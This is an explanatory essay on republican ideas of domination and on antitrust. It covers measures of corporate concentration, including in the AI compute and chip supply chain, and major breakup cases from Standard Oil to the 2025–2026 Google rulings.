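The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that in Roman thought, slaves were unfree no matter how much their masters let them do, because the masters could withdraw that permission whenever they wished.

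Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, sets out Pettit's three conditions for one person to have this kind of power over another. The person with power must be able to interfere, meaning to worsen the other's choices more or less on purpose. That person must be able to do so with impunity and at will. And the interference must affect choices that the other person is in a position to make.

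Suppose that the bridge closes and the rivals of Northline, the imaginary ferry company, shut down. Northline's owner could now charge $9 but keeps the fare at $5 because he likes his passengers. One of them is a nurse who works across the river. He has the capacity to interfere with her because he could double her fare or refuse to carry her. No law makes him carry her and no rival will, so he can do this whenever he likes at the cost of one fare. The choice at stake is where she works, which is hers to make. All three conditions hold even while he treats her kindly and charges her $5, because they concern what he could do. The nurse would be wise not to complain to the newspaper about his boats, since he could retaliate.

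Nothing is wrong here under a consumer welfare test, because the fare is at the competitive level. On Pettit's view, the nurse is less free than she would be with a second ferry. A breakup would free her, but so would a law requiring Northline to carry everyone at a published fare, and an income large enough to let her move might too.

The example also shows that a firm's power over people does not always match its market share. Eucken mentions a factory that dominates the market for slide rules. It may have no competitors, yet it has little power over anyone's life, while a landlord with a single house can have a great deal over a tenant with nowhere else to go. Zanitelli (2017), in *Liberdade como não dominação e políticas antitruste*, doubts for this sort of reason that republicans are committed to aggressive antitrust. Zanitelli argues that it is unclear whether monopolies dominate people,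 and that even if they do, it does not follow that the state should fight all of them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny goes further and doubts that a loss of freedom is the right complaint. He thinks people object to being placed beneath someone else, which is a complaint about inequality, though the nurse has a grievance on either account.

### Employers and platforms

Elizabeth Anderson applies the idea to work. In her lecture *Private Government* (2015), she says a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if those it governs have no say in it and no right to have their interests considered. She argues that most modern workplaces are private governments.

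Anderson's examples include employers' control over workers' lives outside work. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to workers' homes without warning and paid its $5 daily wage only to those who kept their houses clean and did not drink. More recently, Pennsylvania State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they would not answer a health survey that asked about their sex lives and pregnancy plans. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and by Anderson's account only about half of workers have even partial protection for what they say off duty.

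A boss's legal powers over workers depend little on the size of the firm. If a court split Ford into five companies, each worker would still have a boss with the same powers. The breakup would help workers mainly by giving them four more places to apply.

In *Artificial Sovereigns* (2018), the law professor K. Sabeel Rahman makes a similar argument about technology companies, comparing them to rulers without a constitution. A merchant who sells through Amazon has to follow rules that Amazon writes and can change. Rahman wants to make this power contestable, which need not mean eliminating it. He suggests giving users a voice, regulating platforms as public utilities, breaking up the largest, and separating functions, so that Amazon could run its marketplace or sell its own goods there but not both. He accepts that this would end some kinds of innovation but still thinks the changes are worthwhile.

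### The option to leave

Taylor largely accepts the reply to Anderson that an unhappy worker can quit, provided employers compete. His example of domination is Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company was nearly the only employer for decades. A boss there could pay less than the work was worth, play favourites and mistreat people who had nowhere else to go. If there are many employers and workers can move between them without loss, a boss can do none of this, because anyone he mistreats will leave. Taylor therefore wants the state to make leaving easier, through antitrust suits, relocation vouchers or a basic income, rather than regulate life inside the firm. He compares accepting a manager's orders to letting a sushi chef choose the meal. The diner gives up some control but is not at the chef's mercy, because there are other restaurants.

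Leaving a job usually costs more than leaving a restaurant. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, could earn $19 in another town, and would have to spend $6,000 to move. Over a 2,000-hour year, quitting would cost her $8,000, so her employer can make her worse off by up to that amount before she leaves. The right to quit limits an employer's power, but it does so less for workers with specialized skills, sick relatives or few savings. A merchant who makes four-fifths of her sales on one platform is in much the same position. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, Anderson thinks leaving is viable for only a small minority of workers.

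Arnold, in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, argues that even strong competition for workers and an unconditional income would not be enough to free workers from domination. Market pressure forces employers to maximize profit, so they often have to use their power against their workers' interests. Pettit sometimes calls power arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, and sometimes when it fails to track the interests of the people under it. Taylor relies on the first meaning and Arnold on the second. A firm in a fiercely competitive market has little discretion, but it may have to speed up the production line to survive, even if this is bad for its workers. Dispersing power therefore frees people on the first meaning, but on the second it may only leave them with employers whom competition forces to act against their interests.

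### Is the state the greater danger?

A state strong enough to break up companies could dominate people too. Taylor quotes the political theorist Frank Lovett, who warns that a government able to police every private relationship "might itself become a great source of domination." A government's power can also be harder to escape than a company's, because a government can jail people and leaving a country is harder than leaving a job.

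Pettit's conditions apply to officials as well as to owners. Under section 32f, the Bundeskartellamt has the capacity to interfere with a company that broke no rule. Whether it can do so at will depends on how tightly the law binds it. The need for a published inquiry, the deadline and the right of appeal to a court all limit its discretion. But Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Germany Adopts Competition Enforcement Act* (2023) points out that the act never defines the distortion of competition that triggers this power. A company that cannot tell what would trigger a breakup has a reason to keep officials happy.

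This objection applies more to vague powers than to structural limits. A fixed rule, such as a ban on owning both a railway and the mines it serves, leaves an official very little to decide. An order to sell a business also ends once the sale is complete, whereas a regulator who approves a monopoly's prices can trade that approval for favors every year. Eucken wanted to dissolve monopolies where possible partly so that the state would have fewer powerful firms to supervise, and therefore fewer whose pressure it had to resist.

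### Mergers and lobbying

*Competition Law and Democracy* (2024) claims that only the republican idea of liberty can explain why concentrated economic power undermines democracy, and that theories about special interests capturing the state cannot. That seems too strong, because capture can be explained without any theory of freedom. Suppose a change in the law would earn ten firms $1 million each, and a campaign for it costs $1.5 million. No firm will pay for the campaign alone, and each may hope that the others will. If three of them merge, the new firm stands to gain $3 million and will pay for the whole campaign. A merger could also reduce lobbying, though, because the merged firm needs only one office in Washington instead of several.

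In *Political Power and Market Power*, the economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti matched American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions, and compared political spending before and after each merger. Lobbying rose substantially after mergers and stayed higher, both for the firms and for their industries' trade associations. Some companies set up their first in-house lobbying teams. The evidence for a rise in campaign contributions was weaker.

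Firms might merge and lobby for the same reason, such as a new regulation they see coming. A second statistical method, meant to guard against this problem, gave similar results. The study is good evidence that mergers increase political effort, but weaker evidence that they increase influence, because a firm can spend more and still lose. If the effect comes from size, a merger between firms in unrelated markets could also increase political effort without raising any price.

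### Monopoly and the Nazi regime

*Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane, 2018) recounts that when Congress tightened American merger law in 1950, the framers of the new act argued that industrial concentration had enabled the rise of Nazism in Germany. Tim Wu, the Brandeisian law professor, revived the argument in 2018.

Wu's argument is weak as an account of how Hitler came to power. Big business in Germany largely opposed Hitler in the crucial years before he became chancellor in January 1933. Wu cited a history of IG Farben, the giant chemical combine, to support his argument. A reply from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that the book shows how Farben profited from Nazi war aims and helped build the Holocaust, but not that concentration brings such regimes to power.

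Daniel Crane, a law professor at Michigan, has a better case about the period after Hitler took office, when most of the mechanisms listed in *Fascism and Monopoly* (Crane 2020) operated. The regime let large firms earn monopoly profits in return for their support. In June 1933 it made cartel membership compulsory, which let it control whole industries at once. The U.S. War Department later judged that the Nazis would have been "helpless" without the administrative structure of the big firms. Crane contrasts this control of industry with Hitler's less secure hold on the army and the churches.

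Concentration more plausibly made the Nazi dictatorship easier to run than caused it. The regime created some of that concentration itself by making cartels compulsory. An antitrust law would have had to act early, for instance by stopping the 1925 merger that formed IG Farben, because a government that could make cartels compulsory is unlikely to have let a court dissolve one.

American occupation officials acted on the stronger theory when they set up a Decartelization Branch to teach Germans that political democracy could not long survive without economic democracy. According to Crane's *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, the branch closed in 1949 with one major success, the breakup of IG Farben, after American generals had protected scores of other large firms on its list. West Germany became a stable democracy even though those firms had been protected.

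## How is the power of the largest firms measured?

The Decartelization Branch in occupied Germany worked from a list of firms it considered too powerful. Drawing up such a list requires choosing how to measure power. Antitrust agencies mostly measure firms' shares of particular markets. Economists have also measured shares of the whole economy, the gap between prices and costs, and who controls whom through shareholdings. These measures often conflict, and a firm that ranks as very large on one can seem negligible on another.

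### Shares of a single market

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, one defines a market, squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest firms, so the leader here makes 40% of the sales but contributes more than half of the score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 3.3. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), and use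 that threshold mainly to screen mergers.

The score, like Northline's market share, depends on how the market is defined. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, notes that Jeff Bezos told Congress in 2020 that Amazon had less than 1% of a $25 trillion global market. With the market defined that way, Amazon adds less than one point to the index. Its share of American online shopping is many times larger, and the difference in points is larger still because the index squares each firm's share.

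The index also misses a firm's total size across markets, however those markets are defined. Suppose a firm called Omnia has 5% of each of a hundred markets, each worth $10 billion a year. In each market, 19 local firms also have 5% apiece. The index in each market is 20 × 5² = 500, so none looks concentrated. But Omnia takes in $50 billion a year, while each local firm takes in $500 million. Omnia could afford to lose money in one market for years to ruin the firms there, and it could use a single lobbying office for all hundred markets.

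*Trends in Aggregate Concentration in the United States* (White, 2002) studies the kind of size that this index does not measure. In an earlier draft, White imagines an American economy of 100 companies that all sell in every market. Each market would look almost perfectly competitive, yet the average company would have about a million employees. He adds that these companies might compete less than one would expect from the index because they would meet in so many markets. A company that cut its prices in one market could expect the others to retaliate elsewhere.

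### Shares of the whole economy

Measures of aggregate concentration give the largest firms' share of a whole economy rather than of a single market. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made one of the first in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They added up the assets of the 200 largest American nonfinancial companies from 1909 to 1929 and found that these companies had come to own nearly half of all nonfinancial corporate assets. They projected that 200 corporations would carry on 70% of economic activity by 1950 if the trend continued. Brandeis drew on their work in his *Liggett* dissent. Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, writes that Means considered this concentration a far bigger problem than the separation of ownership from control, which is what the book is now known for.

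The trend did not continue. A later FTC series, which White reviews, shows that the largest nonfinancial companies' share of assets fell slightly between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, and faster in the 1980s.

White thinks the best measure to add up across firms is value added, a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for supplies. Total sales count the same steel twice, once when the steelmaker sells it and again when the carmaker sells the car. Total assets count a factory twice if a bank lent the money to build it, because the loan is an asset of the bank. But the government collected value added by company only for manufacturing, so White used census data on jobs and payroll from 1988 to 1998. Despite a huge wave of mergers, the 100 largest companies' share of jobs fell until the mid-1990s and then rose back to roughly its old level. His figures imply that these companies had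 about 11% of the jobs covered in 1998, an average of 117,000 each. White and Yang (2017), in *What Has Been Happening to Aggregate Concentration in the U.S. Economy*, extended the series to 2014 and found a moderate rise, though not above the levels of the early 1980s.

A century of tax records gives a very different impression. The Internal Revenue Service has long published tables that sort corporations into size brackets. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) digitized these tables for 1918 to 2018 and fitted a curve to the brackets to estimate the share of the top 1%.

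| Measure | Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Top 1% of corporations | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Assets | Top 0.1% | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Sales | Top 1% | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| Net income | Top 1% | 60% (1918) | 79% (1974) |

The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services and trade afterwards.

Part of the conflict with White comes from different definitions of a large company. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000, most of them little known. New small firms can raise the top 1% share by increasing the number of companies in that group. To check for this, Kwon and colleagues compared the top 1% with the top 10% and also tracked a fixed number of businesses (5,000). Concentration still rose on both measures. But they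 note that studies of a few giants, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends.

The rest of the conflict comes from differences in what is counted. The largest 1% of firms by employees had roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century, according to Conversable Economist's *The Growth of Big Business, 1900-2020* (2026). Large firms' share of machines, buildings and software has grown much faster than their share of workers.

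The same pattern appears outside America. In Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, the top 1% of firms held around 40% of corporate equity capital in the early 1900s and over 70% in recent decades, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Business Concentration around the World* (2026). These countries have had quite different competition laws, so it is hard to attribute the whole American rise to weak antitrust enforcement.

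### Markups

A markup is the gap between a product's price and its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. It measures market power more directly than market share does, but companies do not publish their marginal costs, so economists Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated them from the accounts of listed American firms since 1955.

Suppose a firm sells $100 million of goods and spends $70 million on inputs that vary with output, such as materials and factory labour. Suppose also that 10% more of these inputs would yield 8.5% more goods. If the firm charged only its marginal cost, it would spend 85% of its revenue on these inputs. It spends 70%, so its price is 0.85 ÷ 0.70 = 1.21 times its marginal cost, a markup of 21%. If the inputs cost only $53 million, the markup would be 60%. The average markup rose by a similar amount, from 21% in 1980 to 61% in recent years,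 according to results summarized by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the increase came from firms whose markups were already high.

Estimated markups depend heavily on which costs the accounts treat as variable. A firm that replaces factory workers with programmers and advertising staff moves spending from variable costs to overheads, so its estimated markup rises even if it has no more freedom to set prices. ITIF, a think tank sceptical of claims about rising monopoly, argues in *Monopoly Myths* (2020) that if accounts undervalue software, brands and research, they understate a firm's costs and make it look more profitable than it is. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, and only a slight increase since the 1980s. That suggests a good part of the extra markup paid for overheads, though it does not rule out an increase in market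 power.

A markup also doesn't measure a firm's size. The slide-rule factory that Eucken mentioned could have a very high markup, while a supermarket chain with thin margins may employ a million people.

### Networks of ownership

Shareholdings can give one firm power over many others that market-share tables list separately. In 2011, Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston mapped the owners of some 43,000 transnational corporations, using a 2007 database. For each shareholder, they added up the revenue of the firms it could control, directly or through chains of companies. They found that 737 shareholders controlled 80% of the total revenue. A tightly connected core of 147 firms, most of them banks and other financial companies, controlled almost 40%.

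These numbers depend on assumptions about how shareholdings translate into control, such as that a majority shareholder has full control. Many of the financial firms held shares for their clients and may rarely have voted them. The map also does not show that the 147 companies ever acted together, and Kwon and colleagues know of no strong evidence that companies with the same investors directly coordinate their production. Economists have devised a modified HHI to account for such shared owners. Lehman Brothers ranked among the 50 most powerful shareholders in the 2007 data and went bankrupt the next year.

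Berle and Means had looked at who controlled each company from within. They classed a company as under management control if no shareholder held a large enough block of its stock, usually at least 20%. By Bratton's account, these companies held 58% of the corporate wealth that Berle and Means examined. At a conference in 1982, George Stigler and Claire Friedland reported no sign that the managers of such companies paid themselves more, and little sign that the companies earned less. These findings are a fair reply to the charge that managers were robbing shareholders, but they don't show how much power the managers had over everyone else.

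### More national giants, more local choice

The main dispute about rising concentration is whether the national figures measure anything a customer would notice. If ten towns of equal size each have a single independent grocer, the HHI is 10,000 in every town but only 1,000 nationally, because each grocer has a tenth of national sales. If a chain then opens a store in every town and takes half of each town's sales, the HHI falls to 5,000 locally but rises to 2,750 nationally.

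Something like this seems to have happened in America. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that national product-market concentration rose from 1990 to 2014 while local concentration fell. C. Lanier Benkard and colleagues, who defined products narrowly, as an antitrust court would, found that the HHI of the median market fell between 1994 and 2019.

Akimitsu explains the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that rising concentration, even in a properly defined market, does not by itself show market power. Efficient firms may have won customers from worse ones, so an investigator has to ask why concentration rose in each market. But Gustavo Grullon and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s, and that profit margins had risen without a matching gain in efficiency. Neither point settles the matter for every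 industry, and Shapiro's advice to look market by market is sound for a court that cares about consumers.

The local measure is less useful to a Brandeisian. Shoppers in the ten towns have more choice than before, but a peach grower who used to sell to ten equal buyers now faces one that buys half the crop. The chain's head office can also decide which town loses a store. The national figure of 50% is the relevant one for both concerns, regardless of local competition.

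### What to count if price is not the concern

Assets are a reasonable measure of what a firm could spend on a fight with a rival or a government. But asset totals depend on accounting rules, and when White wrote, two otherwise identical mergers could produce very different totals. Employment measures how many people work under a firm's orders, which is what worried Anderson, but it would understate the power of a company that ran mostly on software. Lobbying records relate more closely to political power, though they measure a firm's effort rather than its influence.

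Control of an input that others need is harder to measure, and prices can be a poor guide to it. For example, some chips use the metal gallium. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, tripling its price raises that cost by only 0.2%. But if the supplier refuses to sell, nobody can make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and it banned exports of the metal to the United States in 2024.

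A better measure of this kind of power is how much other people would lose, and for how long, if the supplier refused to deal with them. This is close to the republican idea of domination and to the earlier calculation of what a worker loses by quitting. It requires estimating how quickly buyers could find a substitute, which raises many of the same difficulties as defining a market.

### Compute, chips and models

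Akimitsu applied the HHI to each stage of the AI supply chain, with figures as of July 2026.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19%, one provider | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three firms together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90%, TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 |
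| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML of the Netherlands | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |

The stages nearest the user are the least concentrated, although most of the public debate is about them. The first row is the least reliable because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of its traffic, so it poorly represents the many people who use ChatGPT directly. The last row counts countries rather than firms, a choice that also changes the result for models. Based on the number of frontier models released, the index for developers is around 500 when counted by organization but more than 5,000 when counted by home country, because almost all of them are American or Chinese.

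Akimitsu also reports an analyst's estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. That share alone would put the index at nearly 7,400. The estimate probably leaves out chips that companies make for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed. Google's own chips therefore supply nearly a fifth of the total.

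Computing power, or compute, can be counted by owner or by user. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks users instead. It estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges of these estimates are wide, and DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI.

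How concentrated those five laboratories look depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a main estimate of roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide. The five laboratories' shares of that total add only about 325 points to the HHI, but if the market includes only the five, the HHI is about 2,200, which is above the agencies' line. The first figure could rise quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading laboratories together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years.

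OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, now part of SpaceX. Google and xAI make models that compete with Anthropic's. A table of compute users puts Anthropic well ahead of SpaceXAI, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needs a data centre SpaceX owns.

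## When do courts break up a dominant firm, and what follows?

Anthropic's reliance on a competitor's data centre resembles the position of American oil refiners in the 1870s, who had to ship on railroads that gave Standard Oil better rates. Many of them later depended on Standard's own pipelines. Standard used these advantages to take over most of the industry, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

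### How Standard Oil reached 90%

Standard Oil was well run and ruthless. According to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*, John D. Rockefeller placed his first refinery near two railroads and a waterway and made his own barrels for half the market price. When a glut of refineries pushed prices down, he bought the weak ones and forced out owners who would not sell. In 1871 Standard and a few other Cleveland refiners formed the South Improvement Company with the railroads, which were to raise freight rates on oil and pay rebates to the members. Pennsylvania soon cancelled the South Improvement Company's charter, but Rockefeller went on buying struggling rivals, often with Standard stock. By 1879 he controlled about 90% of American refining.

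The federal government sued in 1906, by which time a holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, owned the group's businesses. Standard's share of refining was already falling as drillers found oil in Texas and elsewhere, and it was down to roughly two-thirds by 1911. Standard argued that "restraint of trade" was an old legal term for limits on a person's freedom to make contracts, and that its own contracts were lawful.

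The Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil on May 15, 1911. Chief Justice Edward White held that the Sherman Act forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade, which is the origin of the rule of reason. He found Standard's restraints unreasonable because it had bought up or driven out so many rivals that he inferred it intended to exclude them. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the breakup but protested that his colleagues had added the word "unreasonable" to the statute.

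### The same owners in every company

The order required the holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, to give its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Someone who had owned 1% of Standard Oil of New Jersey now owned 1% of it and of each of the other companies. Rockefeller had held about a quarter of Standard Oil of New Jersey, so he now held about a quarter of each of the 34 companies.

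These shareholders had little reason to want the companies to compete. Suppose two of the companies earn $10 million a year each. One cuts its prices and raises its profit to $12 million, while the other's profit falls to $5 million. A shareholder with a quarter of both loses $750,000 a year, but would gain $500,000 if he owned a quarter of the first company only. The successors that sold kerosene and petrol had also inherited separate territories, and for years they mostly stayed in them.

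A court can stop the same shareholders from controlling two companies by ordering them to sell their stock in one or the other. A federal judge ordered this in the *Alcoa* litigation in 1950 for the main shareholders of both Alcoa and its Canadian offshoot.

### Rockefeller's fortune and Burton's stills

Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues (2004), in *Titan Agonistes*, report that Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the ruling that broke up Standard Oil. They also tested whether the company's shares did unusually well or badly when news of the main events in the case came out, and found no statistically significant reactions. They conclude that investors expected the breakup to be ineffective.

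That is a reasonable explanation, but investors may also have expected the ruling and adjusted the share price beforehand. Even if the owners gained, the breakup could still have affected other people, since separate companies can be worth more than a single one if they are better run.

Evidence on inventions suggests that the breakup of Standard Oil did have an effect. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) also studied Standard Oil and found that patenting in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% after the breakup compared with other technologies (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). They attribute the rise to Standard no longer using its control of transport to exclude other refiners and drillers. This is hard to prove because Congress had declared interstate oil pipelines open to all shippers in 1906, and cars were creating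 huge new demand for petrol in the same years.

One well-known invention fits a different explanation, that the breakup gave managers more independence even though the owners stayed the same. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, had found a way to get about twice as much petrol from a barrel of crude by heating heavy oil under pressure. Head office in New York refused to pay for the equipment. After the breakup, Burton needed approval only from the directors of Standard Oil of Indiana. They gave it, and he received his patent in 1913.

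Many of Standard Oil's successor companies eventually recombined. Standard Oil of New York merged with another successor, Vacuum Oil, in 1931, and the combined company became Mobil. Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. Between 1987 and 2000, BP bought three other successors: Standard Oil of Ohio, Standard Oil of Indiana and Atlantic. These mergers did not restore the monopoly, because by then the industry was far larger and had many other big firms.

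### Why breakups became rare

Watzinger and Schnitzer count only one breakup of an American monopolist under Section 2 in the past hundred years, that of the Bell telephone system in 1984. Courts ordered smaller sales of assets in that time but became reluctant to divide a whole company.

The change began with U.S. Steel, which the banker J. P. Morgan had assembled in 1901 from companies that made about two-thirds of the country's steel. The government sued in 1911 and lost in the Supreme Court in 1920, by four votes to three. Brandeis, by then a justice, took no part. The majority wrote that the law "does not make mere size an offence". U.S. Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, had held dinners at which steelmakers discussed prices, but the company had stopped holding them before the suit. The majority thought the dinners counted in the company's favour, since a firm that could set prices alone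 would not have needed its rivals' help. It also feared that a breakup would damage foreign trade.

A judge may also find that a firm broke antitrust law but see no way to divide it. In 1953 a judge refused the government's request to split the United Shoe Machinery Corporation into three companies, because the company built all its machines in one Massachusetts factory, with one set of tools and one workforce. He relied on conduct remedies instead. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that he had to go further if these had not restored competition, and the company then agreed to give up enough business to cut its market share to about a third.

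Microsoft came closer to a breakup than any other large technology company since Bell. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that it had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system, mainly against Netscape's web browser. In June 2000 he ordered it to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the main finding against Microsoft but threw out the breakup. Jackson had held no hearing on remedies and had explained his choice only briefly. He had also talked privately to reporters about the case, so the court removed him from it.

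The appeals court also made breakups harder to get in later cases. It wanted a clearer causal connection between the illegal acts and the monopoly before a judge divided a company. If Netscape would have failed anyway, Microsoft would have kept its dominance without breaking the law, and a breakup would take away a position it had won fairly. The court added that a company that had grown mostly from within has no obvious places to divide it, unlike one assembled through mergers. The Justice Department dropped its request for a breakup that September.

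### Did the breakups fail?

The economist Robert Crandall made the best-known argument against breakups in his 2001 paper *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*. He reviewed the cases in which the government had won structural relief and found very little evidence, except in the Bell case, that this relief had raised output or lowered prices. Even with Bell, he thought regulators could have done as well by requiring local telephone companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines.

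The Standard Oil case partly supports Crandall, since the company's market share was falling before the Supreme Court ordered its breakup. But much of what went wrong after the breakup came from giving the same shareholders a stake in every successor company, which a different order could have avoided. Crandall also concentrated on prices and output, so he could have missed an effect on invention. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting rose after the Bell breakup, beyond what decades of conduct rules had achieved. That weakens his argument about equal access, at least for innovation, though it does not show that telephone customers paid less than they would have under an equal-access rule.

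Those two breakups were largely vertical, meaning that they separated a bottleneck, such as a pipeline or a local telephone network, from businesses that depended on it. The economist Felix Poege has studied a horizontal breakup, in which the successors made similar products. In 1952 the Allies divided the German chemical combine IG Farben mainly into BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. Because they did this in response to its role in the war, rather than to how its markets were developing, the effects are easier to separate from other trends than in an ordinary antitrust case.

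Poege found that patenting rose strongly in the fields where the breakup of IG Farben had reduced concentration. Most of the rise came from German firms that had never belonged to IG Farben, although its successors also patented more. Postwar Germany was an unusual setting, and we can learn little about dye prices from patents. But the result is evidence against the idea that a big laboratory's inventions are lost when its owner is broken up.

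### Google search and Meta

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in web search. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) explains how. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on their browsers and phones. Few people change a default, so these contracts closed off roughly half of the market to rivals. Rivals had too few users to learn from, so their results stayed worse, which gave users even less reason to switch. Google vice president Mulholland (2026) responds in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google's search engine because they want to.

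The government asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser. He refused in September 2025, largely because he found that Google had imposed the illegal restraints through its contracts, not through its ownership of Chrome. He also thought a sale would be messy and risky, because Chrome relies on Google's own systems and staff. Instead he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results.

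He also refused to ban the payments themselves, although he accepted that a ban could help restore competition. He reasoned that Apple and others would lose money and that browsers and phones might become worse or more expensive. One study presented in evidence predicted that a ban would cut Google's market share significantly but leave consumers worse off, because most of them prefer Google. The Justice Department replies that the study did not measure the long-run benefits of competition.

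AI also affected the outcome. Mehta wrote that its emergence "changed the course of this case", since chatbots might now challenge Google in a way that rival search engines could not. The Justice Department draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that a court should act while the newcomers still have a chance, because Google could use its monopoly profits to outbid them. Investors seem not to have minded the ruling. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the stock of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had gained 45% a year later. Enthusiasm for AI probably explains much of that gain.

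The case against Meta ended before a judge had to choose a remedy. The FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. These would have been easier to separate than Chrome, since both had once been independent companies. But in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist now, regardless of whether it had been one when it bought them. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg found that people spent only a small part of their time on Facebook and Instagram looking at friends' posts, and much of the rest on short videos like those on TikTok and YouTube. He counted those companies as competitors and found that Meta had no monopoly. A slow case can therefore fail because the market changes before the ruling, even if the original purchase harmed competition.

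### "Neither realistic nor needed"

The government's best chance of a breakup was its case against Google's advertising technology business. Websites sell advertising space through a program called an ad server, which offers the space to exchanges, where advertisers bid for it. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, which had 91% of its market, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two by requiring websites to use DFP if they wanted full access to the advertisers on AdX.

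The government asked the judge to make Google sell AdX within a year and publish the code that picks the winning bid in DFP, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). If competition had not returned after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP too. The US Department of Justice's proposed judgment (2025) also provided for a trustee to oversee the sales and a monitor to check compliance with the other terms.

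Brinkema refused to break up Google's ad tech business on September 2, 2026, and released her 106-page opinion two weeks later. She called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed" because she thought the two systems were too closely integrated and rules about data and access could achieve the same result as a sale. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, adds that she accepted Google's argument that courts do not use divestiture in tying cases. She also objected that the government had no committed buyer. PPC Land reports that Microsoft, an obvious candidate, would have faced its own antitrust review, and that the disruption could have hurt small websites that use DFP for free. A sale and the appeals would have taken years, and TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her warning that "imminent industry disruptions caused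 by AI" might overtake it.

The technical risk is one of the stronger reasons against a breakup. Google estimates that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second, and a botched separation would hurt websites that had already paid too much. The lack of a buyer is a weaker reason because it resulted partly from the process. Montoya points out that interested companies told the court they could not commit before examining the business, as is normal in any large purchase. The argument about AI is also weaker because it could rule out a breakup in almost any technology market, and Brinkema accepted that AI had changed advertising technology less than search.

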